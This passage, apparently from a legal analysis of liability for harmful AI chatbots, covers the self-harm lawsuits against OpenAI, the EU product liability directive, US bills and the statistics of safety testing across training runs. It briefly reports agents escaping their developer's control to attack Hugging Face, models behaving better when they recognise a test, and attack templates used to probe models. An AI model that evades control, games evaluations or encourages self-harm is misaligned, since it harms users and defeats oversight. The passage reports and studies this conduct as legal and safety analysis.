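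The companies also relied on the First Amendment's protection of speech, but the court was "not prepared to hold" so early in the case that the app's output is speech. It drew on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model. That doubt is stronger if a model encourages self-harm because of an unlucky training run, since the developer can hardly describe the answer as a message it chose to send.

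The ruling carries limited weight because it comes from one trial court, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court could review it. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope". Still, other judges are moving in the same direction. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) connects *Garcia* to lawsuits over social media addiction, in which a federal court in California had already rejected the argument that a platform is always a service. Berbari and Laws, in *From Code to Courtroom*, add that the California court examined the platforms feature by feature, and note that Ohio and Tennessee statutes define a product as something tangible, so a family there may have no product claim.

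### What the plaintiffs allege

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the suicide of their teenage son, Adam. Courthouse News quotes them as saying that ChatGPT "was functioning exactly as designed" when it validated his most self-destructive thoughts. Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen’s Suicide* quotes their argument that the harm was "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case". Both statements come close to denying that the model had a manufacturing defect.

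In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), the Raines trace the harm to decisions people at OpenAI made. They say the company gave GPT-4o, the model Adam used, a memory for personal details and a human-like manner that kept him talking. They also say OpenAI automatically blocked requests for song lyrics but didn't stop conversations about suicide. According to the complaint, OpenAI's written guidelines had required ChatGPT to refuse requests involving self-harm, but five days before releasing GPT-4o, the company replaced them with a document called the Model Spec, which told the assistant not to "change or quit the conversation" when users raised mental health. The Raines conclude that ChatGPT's answers to Adam were "not random responses".

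They also attack the testing, saying OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into one week to launch a day before a Google event. GPT-4o scored 100 percent in one category of single-question self-harm tests, but 73.5 percent when OpenAI later tested it in longer conversations. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. Sibling runs seem likely to share this weakness, because OpenAI described it as a general problem rather than a fault in one version. Confirming this would require testing the siblings.

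Other California complaints follow the same pattern. The parents of Zane Shamblin plead defective design and failure to warn, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The plaintiffs in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) make the same claims and add negligence. None of these three complaints lists a manufacturing defect claim.

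In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* counts ten claims, two of them concerning product liability. The Florida Attorney General's Office argues that ChatGPT's design fails both of the usual tests, because ordinary consumers wouldn't expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm and because the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. The first argument could help the family in the hypothetical case, since Florida's supreme court decided in 2015 that plaintiffs need not prove a reasonable alternative design. The family could describe what the chatbot did without explaining how training went wrong.

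Two plaintiffs come closer to alleging that something went wrong in production. In *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a cybersecurity professional says that he used ChatGPT productively for two years until it "changed dramatically and without warning". Allan Brooks, who used it for emails and work, describes a similar change in *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). A chatbot may change because the developer has altered its features or instructions, trained a new model with a different recipe, or had an unlucky training run. Users can't tell from their conversations which of these happened, and both men's lawyers blame the design.

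### Why they choose design and warnings

The Raines also had material to support a manufacturing defect claim. They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as explaining that the company publishes the Model Spec to show "how we intend for the model to behave". Under the Model Spec, ChatGPT was supposed to encourage troubled users to seek support and give them crisis resources, so a lawyer could argue that a model that encouraged suicide had departed from its intended design. Geistfeld's objection to treating safety goals as the design would apply. But American procedure lets plaintiffs plead inconsistent theories, so the Raines could have added this claim without giving up the others.

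One reason they didn't is probably that a family starts a lawsuit with only the transcripts and whatever the company has published. That is enough to describe the memory feature, the human-like manner and the missing safeguards, but not to show that a training run was unlucky.

A design claim also gives the plaintiff a more persuasive story, because jurors are more likely to be angry at a company that put long sessions ahead of safety than at one that had bad luck in training. In California, punitive damages require malice, oppression or fraud, so bad luck alone would not justify them. The *Barker* rules also make design claims relatively easy in California, so a manufacturing claim offers less of an advantage there than in Texas. Lawyers who challenge design features can also cite *Garcia*, which treated an AI app as a product for the purpose of such claims.

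This strategy is risky if the problem was an unlucky run. OpenAI could defend each feature as reasonable and quote the plaintiffs' own statement that the model worked exactly as designed. Plaintiffs can usually amend a complaint after seeing the company's records, but they have to know to ask for records of other runs.

### The California cases so far

On February 3, 2026, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy grouped twelve lawsuits over ChatGPT, including those of the Raines, Irwin and Brooks, and paused them all until a single judge could take over. The pause kept both sides from litigating whether the complaints were legally sufficient, which postponed any decision on whether ChatGPT is a product.

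The lawyers who asked for coordination argued that eight of the cases involved the same product and even the same version. That argument would apply equally to an unlucky training run. If OpenAI's records showed that one version was far more dangerous than related versions, the evidence would help everyone that version had harmed. One expert could run the tests for all of them, which would reduce the cost.

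Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that Tech Justice Law, an organisation that represents injured users, filed four more California suits with other lawyers on October 14 and expected the new cases to join the group.

In a Florida case, a woman alleges in federal court that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's defence that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and owed nobody a warning that might have stopped the attack. A developer might similarly say that it could not foresee a particular dangerous answer from a model produced by an unlucky training run. That defence would be less persuasive if the developer knew that some runs turn out badly and released the model without checking for that danger.

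### Suits that don't need a defect

State governments have mostly relied on consumer protection law instead. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction.

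California's November 16 suit against OpenAI is about such agents. In July, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but disclosed only 27 publicly. California sued under its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. It wants a court to order changes, impose penalties of $2,500 per violation, and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations.

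Product law would fit these facts badly. Strict liability applies to companies that sell or distribute a product, and OpenAI was still testing these agents when they attacked a company that had not bought them. Without identifying a defect, the state can argue that OpenAI ran dangerous experiments without enough safeguards and misled people about them. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. If so, the attack looks more like the result of a weakness many models share than of one unlucky run.

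Four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies four days earlier. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they seek court orders under the same California statute.

Consumer protection law could also apply to the hypothetical developer. If the developer advertised its chatbot as safe for people in crisis without checking whether the training run had turned out badly, a state could call the advertising misleading, whether the defect was in manufacturing or design. But California's Unfair Competition Law doesn't compensate a family for a death, so the family would still need a claim under product liability or negligence.

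### The European directive

In Europe, a family won't have to choose among the American categories. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 directive for products companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Berbari and Laws explain that the new directive makes software a product whether the user installs it or reaches it over the internet. Its preamble includes AI systems and treats their developers as manufacturers, but it excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. A developer might therefore argue, as in *Garcia*, that a harmful answer is only information. That argument is weaker in Europe because the directive expressly covers the system that produced the answer.

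Member states must pass laws by the same date to carry out the directive. If a country is late, a family there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Models already on the market stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification counts as a new release. An update with weights from a new training run would probably count as a substantial modification if it changed the chatbot's behaviour enough.

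Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, which was the old test, or the safety that the law requires. Courts must consider factors including the product's foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users. The family in the hypothetical case would argue that people in crisis are entitled to a chatbot that doesn't encourage suicide, without having to say whether the recipe or the run was at fault.

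The same argument might succeed against a typical model. If a court decided that people may expect a chatbot *never* to encourage suicide, the developer would be liable for one harm a month after a normal run and about 100 a month after an unlucky one. Bad luck would increase the number of successful claims without changing the outcome of any of them. If the court tolerated some failures, comparisons with sibling runs and competing chatbots would help it decide how many. Under the directive, however, a product isn't defective merely because a better one is already on sale or appears later, so the family couldn't win just by showing that the developer's next version was safer.

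Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The drafters were thinking of products that change in use, whereas most chatbots run on fixed weights, but the reasoning also suits a developer that lets chance shape a model's behaviour during training.

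The rules on control matter more for chatbots. Courts normally judge a product as it was on the day of its release. If the manufacturer keeps control afterwards, for instance by supplying updates, they judge it as it was when that control ended. A developer that runs the chatbot on its own computers never gives up control. It also cannot escape liability by showing that the original model was safe and a later update caused the problem, so it would be responsible for an update from an unlucky run.

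The directive also helps claimants get evidence. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant material, subject to protection for trade secrets. That could include test results, training logs and records of any other runs. The developer may have to compile its existing records in an understandable form, but nothing in the directive requires it to carry out new training runs.

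The family must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The developer fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use. The preamble gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes.
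- The family still faces excessive difficulties because of technical complexity, and shows that a defect is likely.

The developer can rebut each presumption. It would probably argue that one terrible answer in 10,000 conversations is a known limitation of chatbots, not an obvious malfunction. The family could then turn to the last presumption, which also covers causation. The preamble mentions machine learning as an example of complex technology, so this presumption seems to fit a flaw hidden in billions of weights. In the hypothetical case, the harmful conversation alone makes it 92 percent likely that the run was unlucky, but nobody could calculate that figure without knowing how often the recipe fails.

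The new directive keeps the development-risk defence, for defects that nobody could have discovered, but makes it harder to use for software. The 1985 directive considered what could be known on the day of release, while the new one also considers what could be known for as long as the manufacturer controls the product. A chatbot developer therefore has to keep learning about its model after release, because a new test may expose the flaw six months later. Judges will still have to decide whether the defence fails if only the *type* of defect was discoverable, a point on which English and Dutch courts disagreed under the old directive. The defence may not exist at all in some countries, because the new directive allows member states to keep laws that exclude it. Finland and Luxembourg had excluded it for all products under the old rules.

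Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. A company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law.

### American statutes and bills

American lawmakers have proposed a variety of smaller changes.

| Measure | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
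| California's AB 316 | Bars the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Makes AI systems products and creates a federal claim | Introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 |
| Senate proposals of September 2026 | Would make both makers and users of advanced models liable for misuse | Proposed |
| New Jersey's A5607 | Subjects chatbots to product liability claims | Approved by one Assembly committee on October 19, 2026, and sent to another |
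| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Makes the most capable models products and their developers manufacturers | A model bill for states to adopt, published in July 2026 |

Under AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm can't argue that the AI acted on its own, but can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The hypothetical developer could therefore argue that it had an unlucky run that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. The law doesn't create a new kind of claim, so the family would still have to prove a defect or negligence.

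The AI LEAD Act, a bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue in federal court within four years. Berbari and Laws explain that state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could also sue. A federal claim would be especially valuable in states such as Ohio, whose product statute covers only tangible goods. The proposals of September 2026 are aimed instead at cyberattacks by rogue agents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability, which the senators say would encourage companies to prevent such attacks.

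New Jersey's bill may matter more for an unlucky run because the state's existing Product Liability Act defines a manufacturing defect in unusual detail. A product has such a defect if it deviated from the maker's design specifications, formulae or "performance standards", or from "otherwise identical units manufactured to the same manufacturing specifications or formulae". EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* reports that supporters trace the bill to a model text by the privacy group EPIC and two other organisations.

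If courts applied that definition to chatbots, the family could use either part. A stated limit of one failure in a million crisis conversations looks like a performance standard. Sibling runs follow the same recipe, which is much like a formula. The developer would object that siblings aren't "otherwise identical", because chance changes their weights throughout, and that a model it never trained isn't a unit. These objections are serious, but the statutory comparison is with what the same process usually produces, which is the comparison the family needs.

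The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, is the most detailed of these texts. It defines a frontier model as one that works across at least two areas of human thinking and could do serious harm without meaningful human control, and it treats such a model as a product even if the developer supplies it as a service. A harmful output counts as the product of the model, whether or not anyone foresaw it, which would weaken the argument that the family is suing over ideas. The bill keeps manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn as separate categories under each state's law.

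It also bars the defence that a model acted "unexpectedly or contrary to its design". A developer could then no longer answer a design claim by blaming chance, but it could still answer a manufacturing claim by pointing to its training recipe, since it would be arguing that the model *did* follow its design. In a state that requires proof of a reasonable alternative design, the family would still have to propose one.

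The bill makes that easier by including testing in the definition of a defect. A court would have to consider whether the developer's tests were reasonable in scope, rigour and independence. Following the state of the art would not be a complete defence. Ramakrishnan objects to presenting poor testing as a defect in the product, but the drafters do so openly. Their rule would help a family more if the developer had tested too little than if it had tested well and missed a rare failure.

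When a deployer fine-tunes a model and gets an unlucky copy, the developer would usually remain its legal manufacturer, because routine fine-tuning doesn't count as a substantial alteration. The deployer could be liable too if its actions helped cause the harm. A contract that makes the deployer cover the developer's liability would be void. These rules favour the injured person, who could collect from either company, but they may burden a developer that had no chance to test the copy.

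Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years after release. If records were missing, the court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case. The text doesn't specifically mention the weights of other runs, which would be the best evidence of bad luck in training. It lists occasions for repeating safety tests, such as fine-tuning, a major gain in capability or a change in how the model is deployed. The list, which is not exhaustive, doesn't include a new run of an unchanged recipe.

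## What testing can detect and when a developer must choose another run

The hypothetical chatbot illustrates how much testing it takes to tell whether a run was unlucky. As before, one run in ten is unlucky and produces a model that encourages self-harm in 1 in 10,000 crisis conversations, instead of 1 in 1,000,000.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose the developer puts the model through simulated crisis conversations and counts the answers that encourage self-harm. If the model fails each conversation with probability p, it passes with probability 1 − p. If the conversations are independent of each other, it passes all n of them with probability:

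(1 − p)^n

For the unlucky model, p is 0.0001. Its chance of passing 3,000 tests without a single failure is 0.9999^3,000, or about 74 percent. To catch it with 95 percent probability, the developer must bring the chance of a perfect score down to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With p at 0.0001, n comes to 29,956, or about 30,000 tests.

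By the same approximation, a developer whose model passes all 3,000 of its tests can be 95 percent confident only that the model fails less than once in 1,000 conversations. The developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure to support a promise of no more than one failure in a million conversations.

If a developer ran the recipe 1,000 times and 100 of the runs were unlucky, about 74 of the unlucky models and 897 of the other 900 would pass 3,000 tests. A model that passed would still have a 7.6 percent chance of being unlucky (74 ÷ 971), and its expected harms would be 0.076 × 100 + 0.924 × 1, or about 8.5 a month. Only about 5 of the unlucky models would pass 30,000 tests, along with 873 of the others.

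| What the developer releases | Chance that the run was unlucky | Expected harms a month |
|---|---|---|
| A random run | 10% | 10.9 |
| A random run among those that passed 3,000 tests | 7.6% | 8.5 |
| A random run among those that passed 30,000 tests | 0.6% | 1.6 |

Running 3,000 tests removes less than a quarter of the expected harm, while running 30,000 removes about 86 percent. At a million crisis conversations a month, the chatbot's users would have 30,000 within the first day, and an unlucky model would give about three of those users a harmful answer.

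Longer testing also produces more false alarms. Of the 900 typical models, 27 would fail at least one of 30,000 tests, so about one in five rejected models would be typical. A developer that finds a single failure should therefore test further before discarding an expensive model. In 100,000 tests, an unlucky model fails about ten times on average and a typical one 0.1 times. If the developer rejects only models with three or more failures, it accepts about 3 in 1,000 unlucky models and rejects fewer than 2 in 10,000 typical ones.

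### The duty to test

In a negligence case, the jury would compare the cost of more tests with the harm they would prevent. Suppose clinicians write and grade the test conversations at $100 each, and leave aside for now the cost of replacing a model that fails.

| Increase in testing | Extra cost | Expected harms prevented in a year | Cost per harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| From none to 3,000 | $300,000 | 28 | $11,000 |
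| From 3,000 to 30,000 | $2.7 million | 84 | $32,000 |
| From 30,000 to 100,000, rejecting at three failures | $7 million | 6 | $1.1 million |

Since some of these harms are deaths, a jury could easily find a developer careless for stopping at 3,000 tests, but less easily for stopping at 30,000. If software could run and grade the conversations for $1 each, even the last increase in testing would cost only about $11,000 per harm prevented, and the developer would have little excuse for skipping it.

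The number of users matters as much as the price of a test. A small deployer that fine-tunes the model for a service with 10,000 crisis conversations a month would prevent only a hundredth as many harms with the same tests. Going from 3,000 to 30,000 tests at $100 each would cost that deployer about $3.2 million per harm prevented.

These figures depend on the developer knowing how often and how badly its recipe fails, which it normally doesn't. It can instead decide what failure rate would be intolerable and run enough tests to detect it. For a service of this size, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 harms a month, so the developer could hardly argue that such failures are too rare to test for.

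Courts will also look at what other developers do. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Following regulations is typically necessary to avoid liability but not sufficient. A developer that ran the customary 3,000 tests would therefore have a good defence, though not a complete one if the custom was too lax.

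The arithmetic also makes the family's case harder, because they must show that the missing tests would have made a difference. Suppose the developer skipped a customary set of 3,000 tests. Those tests would have had only a 26 percent chance of catching the unlucky model, so the developer could admit carelessness and still argue that running them would probably have changed nothing. The chance of detection passes 50 percent at about 6,900 tests. Unless the court relaxes the rule on causation, the family must persuade it that reasonable care required at least that many.

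### When another run is worth its cost

If the tests expose a dangerous model, the developer can try to repair it, put a filter around it or train a new one. Suppose the developer knows that the run was unlucky. A new run has a nine in ten chance of preventing 99 harms a month, so it would prevent about 89 a month on average. If a full run costs $100 million and the model stays in service for a year, the developer would pay about $94,000 per harm prevented. A court might well consider that reasonable. But negligence law requires reasonable care, not a particular remedy, so a developer that could get the same improvement from $1 million of extra safety training would not have to train a new model.

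Suppose the developer trains two models from the outset, gives each 3,000 tests and releases the one with fewer failures, choosing at random if they tie. The expected harm is about 8.6 a month, no better than if the developer trains one model and replaces it only if it fails. In most cases both models pass, so the scores don't help the developer choose.

If the developer trains two models, tests each 30,000 times, and releases the better one, it can expect about 2.5 harms a month. It can expect only 1.6 if it instead tests runs one at a time until one passes. The two-model approach does worse because one time in a hundred both models come from unlucky runs and the developer releases one anyway. Testing one at a time also takes only 1.14 runs on average, instead of two. The developer in the example thus has good reason to set a fixed standard, test thoroughly, and train again only after a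 failure.

The case for another run is weaker when sibling models differ only in degree, as they did in the experiment by Chang and colleagues. If failure rates follow a bell curve with the spread they measured (3.44 percentage points), a developer with an exactly average model could expect to lower its failure rate by about 1.4 points if it trained another model and kept the better one. With an overall failure rate of 53 percent, that would prevent fewer than 3 in every 100 failures. A court would be unlikely to require a $100 million run for a reduction that small.

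Repeating only post-training is much cheaper, because the developer reuses the pretrained base model, and it still gives a good part of the benefit. The variance shares that Chang and colleagues measured imply that a new post-training seed typically changes the failure rate by about 2.1 points. On the same bell-curve assumption, the best of ten post-training repeats would fail about 3.2 points less often than average, compared with 5.3 points for the best of ten complete runs. Both figures assume that the developer can measure the failure rates exactly.

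However, cheap repeats of post-training usually don't change which attack prompt works best on a model. Chang and colleagues compared 91 attack templates, which are reusable wordings for disguising or framing a harmful request. The same template worked best on both models in 67 percent of pairs that differed in post-training seed, but in only 27 percent of pairs that differed in pretraining seed. If a dangerous weakness comes from a model's pretraining run, repeating post-training ten times with the same recipe probably won't remove it.

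The same result affects how the developer must test a replacement. Testers can start from the attacks that worked before if the developer has only repeated post-training, but after a new pretraining run they have to search for weaknesses again, because a model that resists the old attacks may fall to different ones. If they repeated only the old tests, the developer could easily conclude that the model had improved when its weaknesses had only changed.

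### A duty to search in discrimination law

American discrimination law comes closest to requiring firms to search among equally good models. Under its disparate impact doctrine, an employer, lender or landlord can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. The plaintiff must first show the disparity. The defendant can then justify the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff still wins by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the same need.

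*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) applies this doctrine to predictive models, such as those that predict whether a borrower will repay a loan. Developers can nearly always find several equally accurate models that approve different people, and some of these have a smaller gap between groups. If a lender could have found such a model with reasonable effort, it can hardly claim that its own model is necessary. Black and colleagues would therefore require a defendant to show, as part of its justification, that it made a reasonable search. The plaintiff could still propose a model that the search had missed.

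The argument for placing this duty on the firm also applies to chatbot developers. The firm has the data, expertise and training software, and the plaintiff often has none of these. Developers already compare many candidates to find the most accurate one, so measuring one more property of each adds little to the cost.

Legal support for such a duty is mixed. After the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in 1971, several appeals courts required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed. In 1975 the Supreme Court said it was for the plaintiff to show an alternative, and Congress adopted that approach in 1991. But in 1978 four federal agencies had said that employers must make a reasonable search for alternatives to justify a hiring test, and some later decisions still put part of the burden on employers.

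Black and colleagues propose several rules about costs, which would transfer easily to AI safety. A firm can't use money already spent on a harmful model to justify keeping it. It should make any improvement that pays for itself, follow practices that independent research has shown to work, and spend more when the disparity is more severe. It should also document why it stopped searching. Under these rules, a developer deciding whether to replace an unlucky run could consider the $100 million that another run would cost, but not the $100 million it had already spent.

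Parties are likely to disagree about whether an alternative model performs as well as the original, as happened with Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants. Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for non-Hispanic white applicants. The monitor then tried every possible subset of the model's inputs, adjusted the training settings, and found several alternatives with smaller gaps. It treated an alternative as equally good if its performance fell within the margin of uncertainty of Upstart's own model. Upstart replied that the alternative would make its predictions unacceptably less accurate, and declined to adopt the monitor's approach. The monitorship took most of two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

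A chatbot developer could raise the same objection if the safer model from another run scored slightly lower on, say, coding. If the monitor's approach applies here, the developer can't claim to have given up anything by choosing the safer model when the difference in scores is no larger than the uncertainty in measuring the released model's performance.

### When a search may stop

Critics of this duty worry that the search could go on forever, since the next model might always be better. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) offer a stopping rule in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. The firm retrains its model with new random choices, keeps the best one so far, and stops when the expected improvement from one more model is worth less than the cost of training it.

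The firm doesn't know the expected improvement, so Hays and colleagues calculate an upper limit. After t models, where t is at least 2, the firm can be 95 percent confident that the chance of the next one beating the best so far is no higher than:

1 − ((t − 1) ÷ 0.05 + 1)^(−1 ÷ (t − 1))

The upper limit on the chance that the next model will be better is 67 percent after five models, 44 percent after ten, and 11 percent after 60. The firm multiplies this limit by the largest average improvement it could expect if the next model were better. Without further assumptions, that improvement is taken to be the whole remaining disparity. The limit holds even though the firm looks at its results after every model and decides whether to continue.

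Hays and colleagues tested the rule on credit and housing data, using simple models that take little computing to train. After about 60 models, each additional one improved the result by only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. A firm that trained a million such models would have wasted effort and might have done better to collect different data.

The developer of a large chatbot may have only one finished model, in which case the limit is practically 100 percent. Under the most cautious version of the rule, it could decline another run only if removing all the remaining harm would be worth less than the run would cost. Thorough testing of the one model can help meet that condition and so justify not training a second. In the hypothetical case, a model that has passed 30,000 tests is still expected to cause about 19 harms a year. At $100 million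 a run, even a perfect replacement would cost more than $5 million per harm prevented. If the developer also knew that one run in ten was unlucky and how unlucky runs differed from the rest, it could calculate that a new run would prevent only about six harms a year, at more than $16 million each.

The discrimination precedent has become weaker in lending. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that ends disparate impact liability under the federal credit discrimination statute. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the earlier "effects test" had prohibited neutral practices with discriminatory effects unless the lender had a business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less discriminatory way. The rule took effect on July 21, but according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows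 Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency's reading of the statute. The rule does not change housing law or state laws on disparate impact, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). None of these laws applies to a chatbot that encourages self-harm, though courts could choose to borrow their reasoning in product or negligence cases.

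### Is a safer sibling an alternative design?

In a product liability case, the family would argue that the sibling model was a "reasonable alternative design" under section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts. Their best evidence would be a safer sibling that the developer had already trained and tested. If the developer had two models of similar ability and released the one with more failures, it could not argue that another run would have cost too much.

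A court should not let the developer use one definition of "design" against the design claim and another against the manufacturing claim. If the design is the training recipe, the sibling has the same design and is not an alternative to it, but then the released model looks like a bad specimen of a good design, which is how the family would describe a manufacturing defect. If the design is the weights themselves, the sibling has a different design and can serve as an alternative.

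If the developer trained only one model, the family must rely on an alternative that was never trained. Section 2(b) helps them because it refers to dangers that "could have been reduced or avoided" by adopting an alternative, which suggests they need only show that the developer could have obtained a safer model. Courts in discrimination cases have demanded more. Black and colleagues explain that in those cases the alternative can't be hypothetical or speculative, and the plaintiff needs evidence that it would reduce the disparity. How much evidence is enough remains disputed.

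In the hypothetical case, another run would have had a 90 percent chance of producing a typical model. That would satisfy the civil standard of proof if the family could prove the 90 percent figure. They might use the developer's records of earlier runs or smaller models trained on the same recipe. But nobody could say exactly what the model from another run would have been like, or whether it would have had some other serious flaw.

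The family could avoid this difficulty by proposing a procedure instead of a model. The developer could have tested each run 30,000 times and trained again after a confirmed failure. This would have reduced expected harms from 10.9 a month to about 1.6, however any particular sibling turned out. Ramakrishnan's objection to treating poor testing as a design defect would apply, but the proposal identifies what the developer could have done before release and what that would have cost.

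Comparing models with hindsight would be unfair to the developer. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, describe a firm that chooses between two models with identical expected performance. After the firm has used one for a while, new data suggest that the other would have discriminated less. A plaintiff who can use that data may win even though the firm had no way to tell the models apart when it chose. The paper also shows that, if no two applicants are identical, one can always construct a rule that is perfectly accurate on one set of past data and has no disparity on another. Such a rule may be useless for new applicants.

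Hindsight would be even more powerful in a chatbot case. The unlucky model still answers 9,999 of 10,000 crisis conversations without encouraging self-harm. An expert could probably get a harmless answer to the fatal conversation from almost any sibling, but that would not show that the sibling was safer overall or that the developer should have preferred it.

Laufer and colleagues would therefore judge an alternative by how well one could reasonably expect it to perform on new cases. They would use the data the firm had before it put the model into use to decide whether it did something wrong, and everything known since to decide what it should do from then on. By that standard, the family's expert should compare failure rates on tests the developer could have run before release. The expert may use the fatal conversation to decide what to test for, but not as the only test.

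### Lucky scores and missed dangers

A developer that compares many models will tend to choose one whose test score was lucky. Suppose ten siblings all have the same true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and the developer tests each one 3,000 times. A model will fail three times on average, but there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of the ten will never fail. If the developer releases that model and publishes its score, users will think it is safer than its siblings when it isn't. To get a fair estimate, the developer should test the chosen model again with conversations that weren't used to choose it.

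Laufer and colleagues measured how well selection works on new data. In one experiment, they retrained a model that predicts people's incomes with up to 100 random seeds and chose the version with the smallest gap between groups. On data not used in the choice, its gap was 0.58 percentage points smaller than the average version's, and its predictions were slightly more useful. But it had the smallest gap of any version on the new data in only about 30 percent of trials. On a much smaller set of German credit data, choosing among seeds did not reliably reduce the gap.

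A careful developer will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to have been the best. Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing firms for this, since it happens in honest searches too. A court should ask whether the developer had good reason for its choice at the time. Otherwise, developers might avoid testing alternatives for fear that every rejected model would become evidence against them. The choice is harder to defend if the rejected model was equally useful and clearly safer on the developer's own tests.

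The formula for the number of tests also depends on how well the tests represent real use. A developer that asks 100 questions 300 times each has 30,000 answers, but it may know nothing about how the model answers other questions. If the unlucky model fails mainly in conversations that last for hours, no number of short tests will expose the problem. The Raines allege this kind of gap in OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o. Developers can't test for uses that nobody has thought of, although a court may decide that they should have anticipated them.

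Developers can also aim their tests at difficult conversations. If the unlucky model fails ten times as often in long exchanges with a desperate user, the developer needs to test only about 3,000 such exchanges to have a 95 percent chance of catching it. The developer can't read the failure rate in ordinary use directly from the result, but it will know that something is wrong.

Grading errors matter more when failures are rare. If the grading software misses half of the harmful answers, the developer needs about 60,000 tests instead of 30,000. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, it will raise about 30 false alarms in 30,000 tests, while an unlucky model produces about three real failures. People would have to read all the flagged answers to find the real failures.

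Models can also recognise that they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). They may behave better in tests than with real users.

### What California and New York require developers to document

Two state laws require developers of the most powerful models to publish information about their safety testing. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York's governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

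The main duties are nearly the same in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The framework must cover how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it reviews the results before deciding to release a model. By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, the developer must also publish summaries of:

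- its assessments of catastrophic risks from that model
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators took part
- any other steps it took under its framework

New York counts a company as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and it has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

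Neither law sets a minimum number of tests or requires a developer to train more than one model. Developers also don't have to disclose in the required summaries how many sibling runs they trained, how the runs compared or why they chose the one they released. A new run of an unchanged recipe would probably count as a new or substantially modified model, because all its weights would differ. But the laws leave it partly to developers to explain in their frameworks when a modification is substantial.

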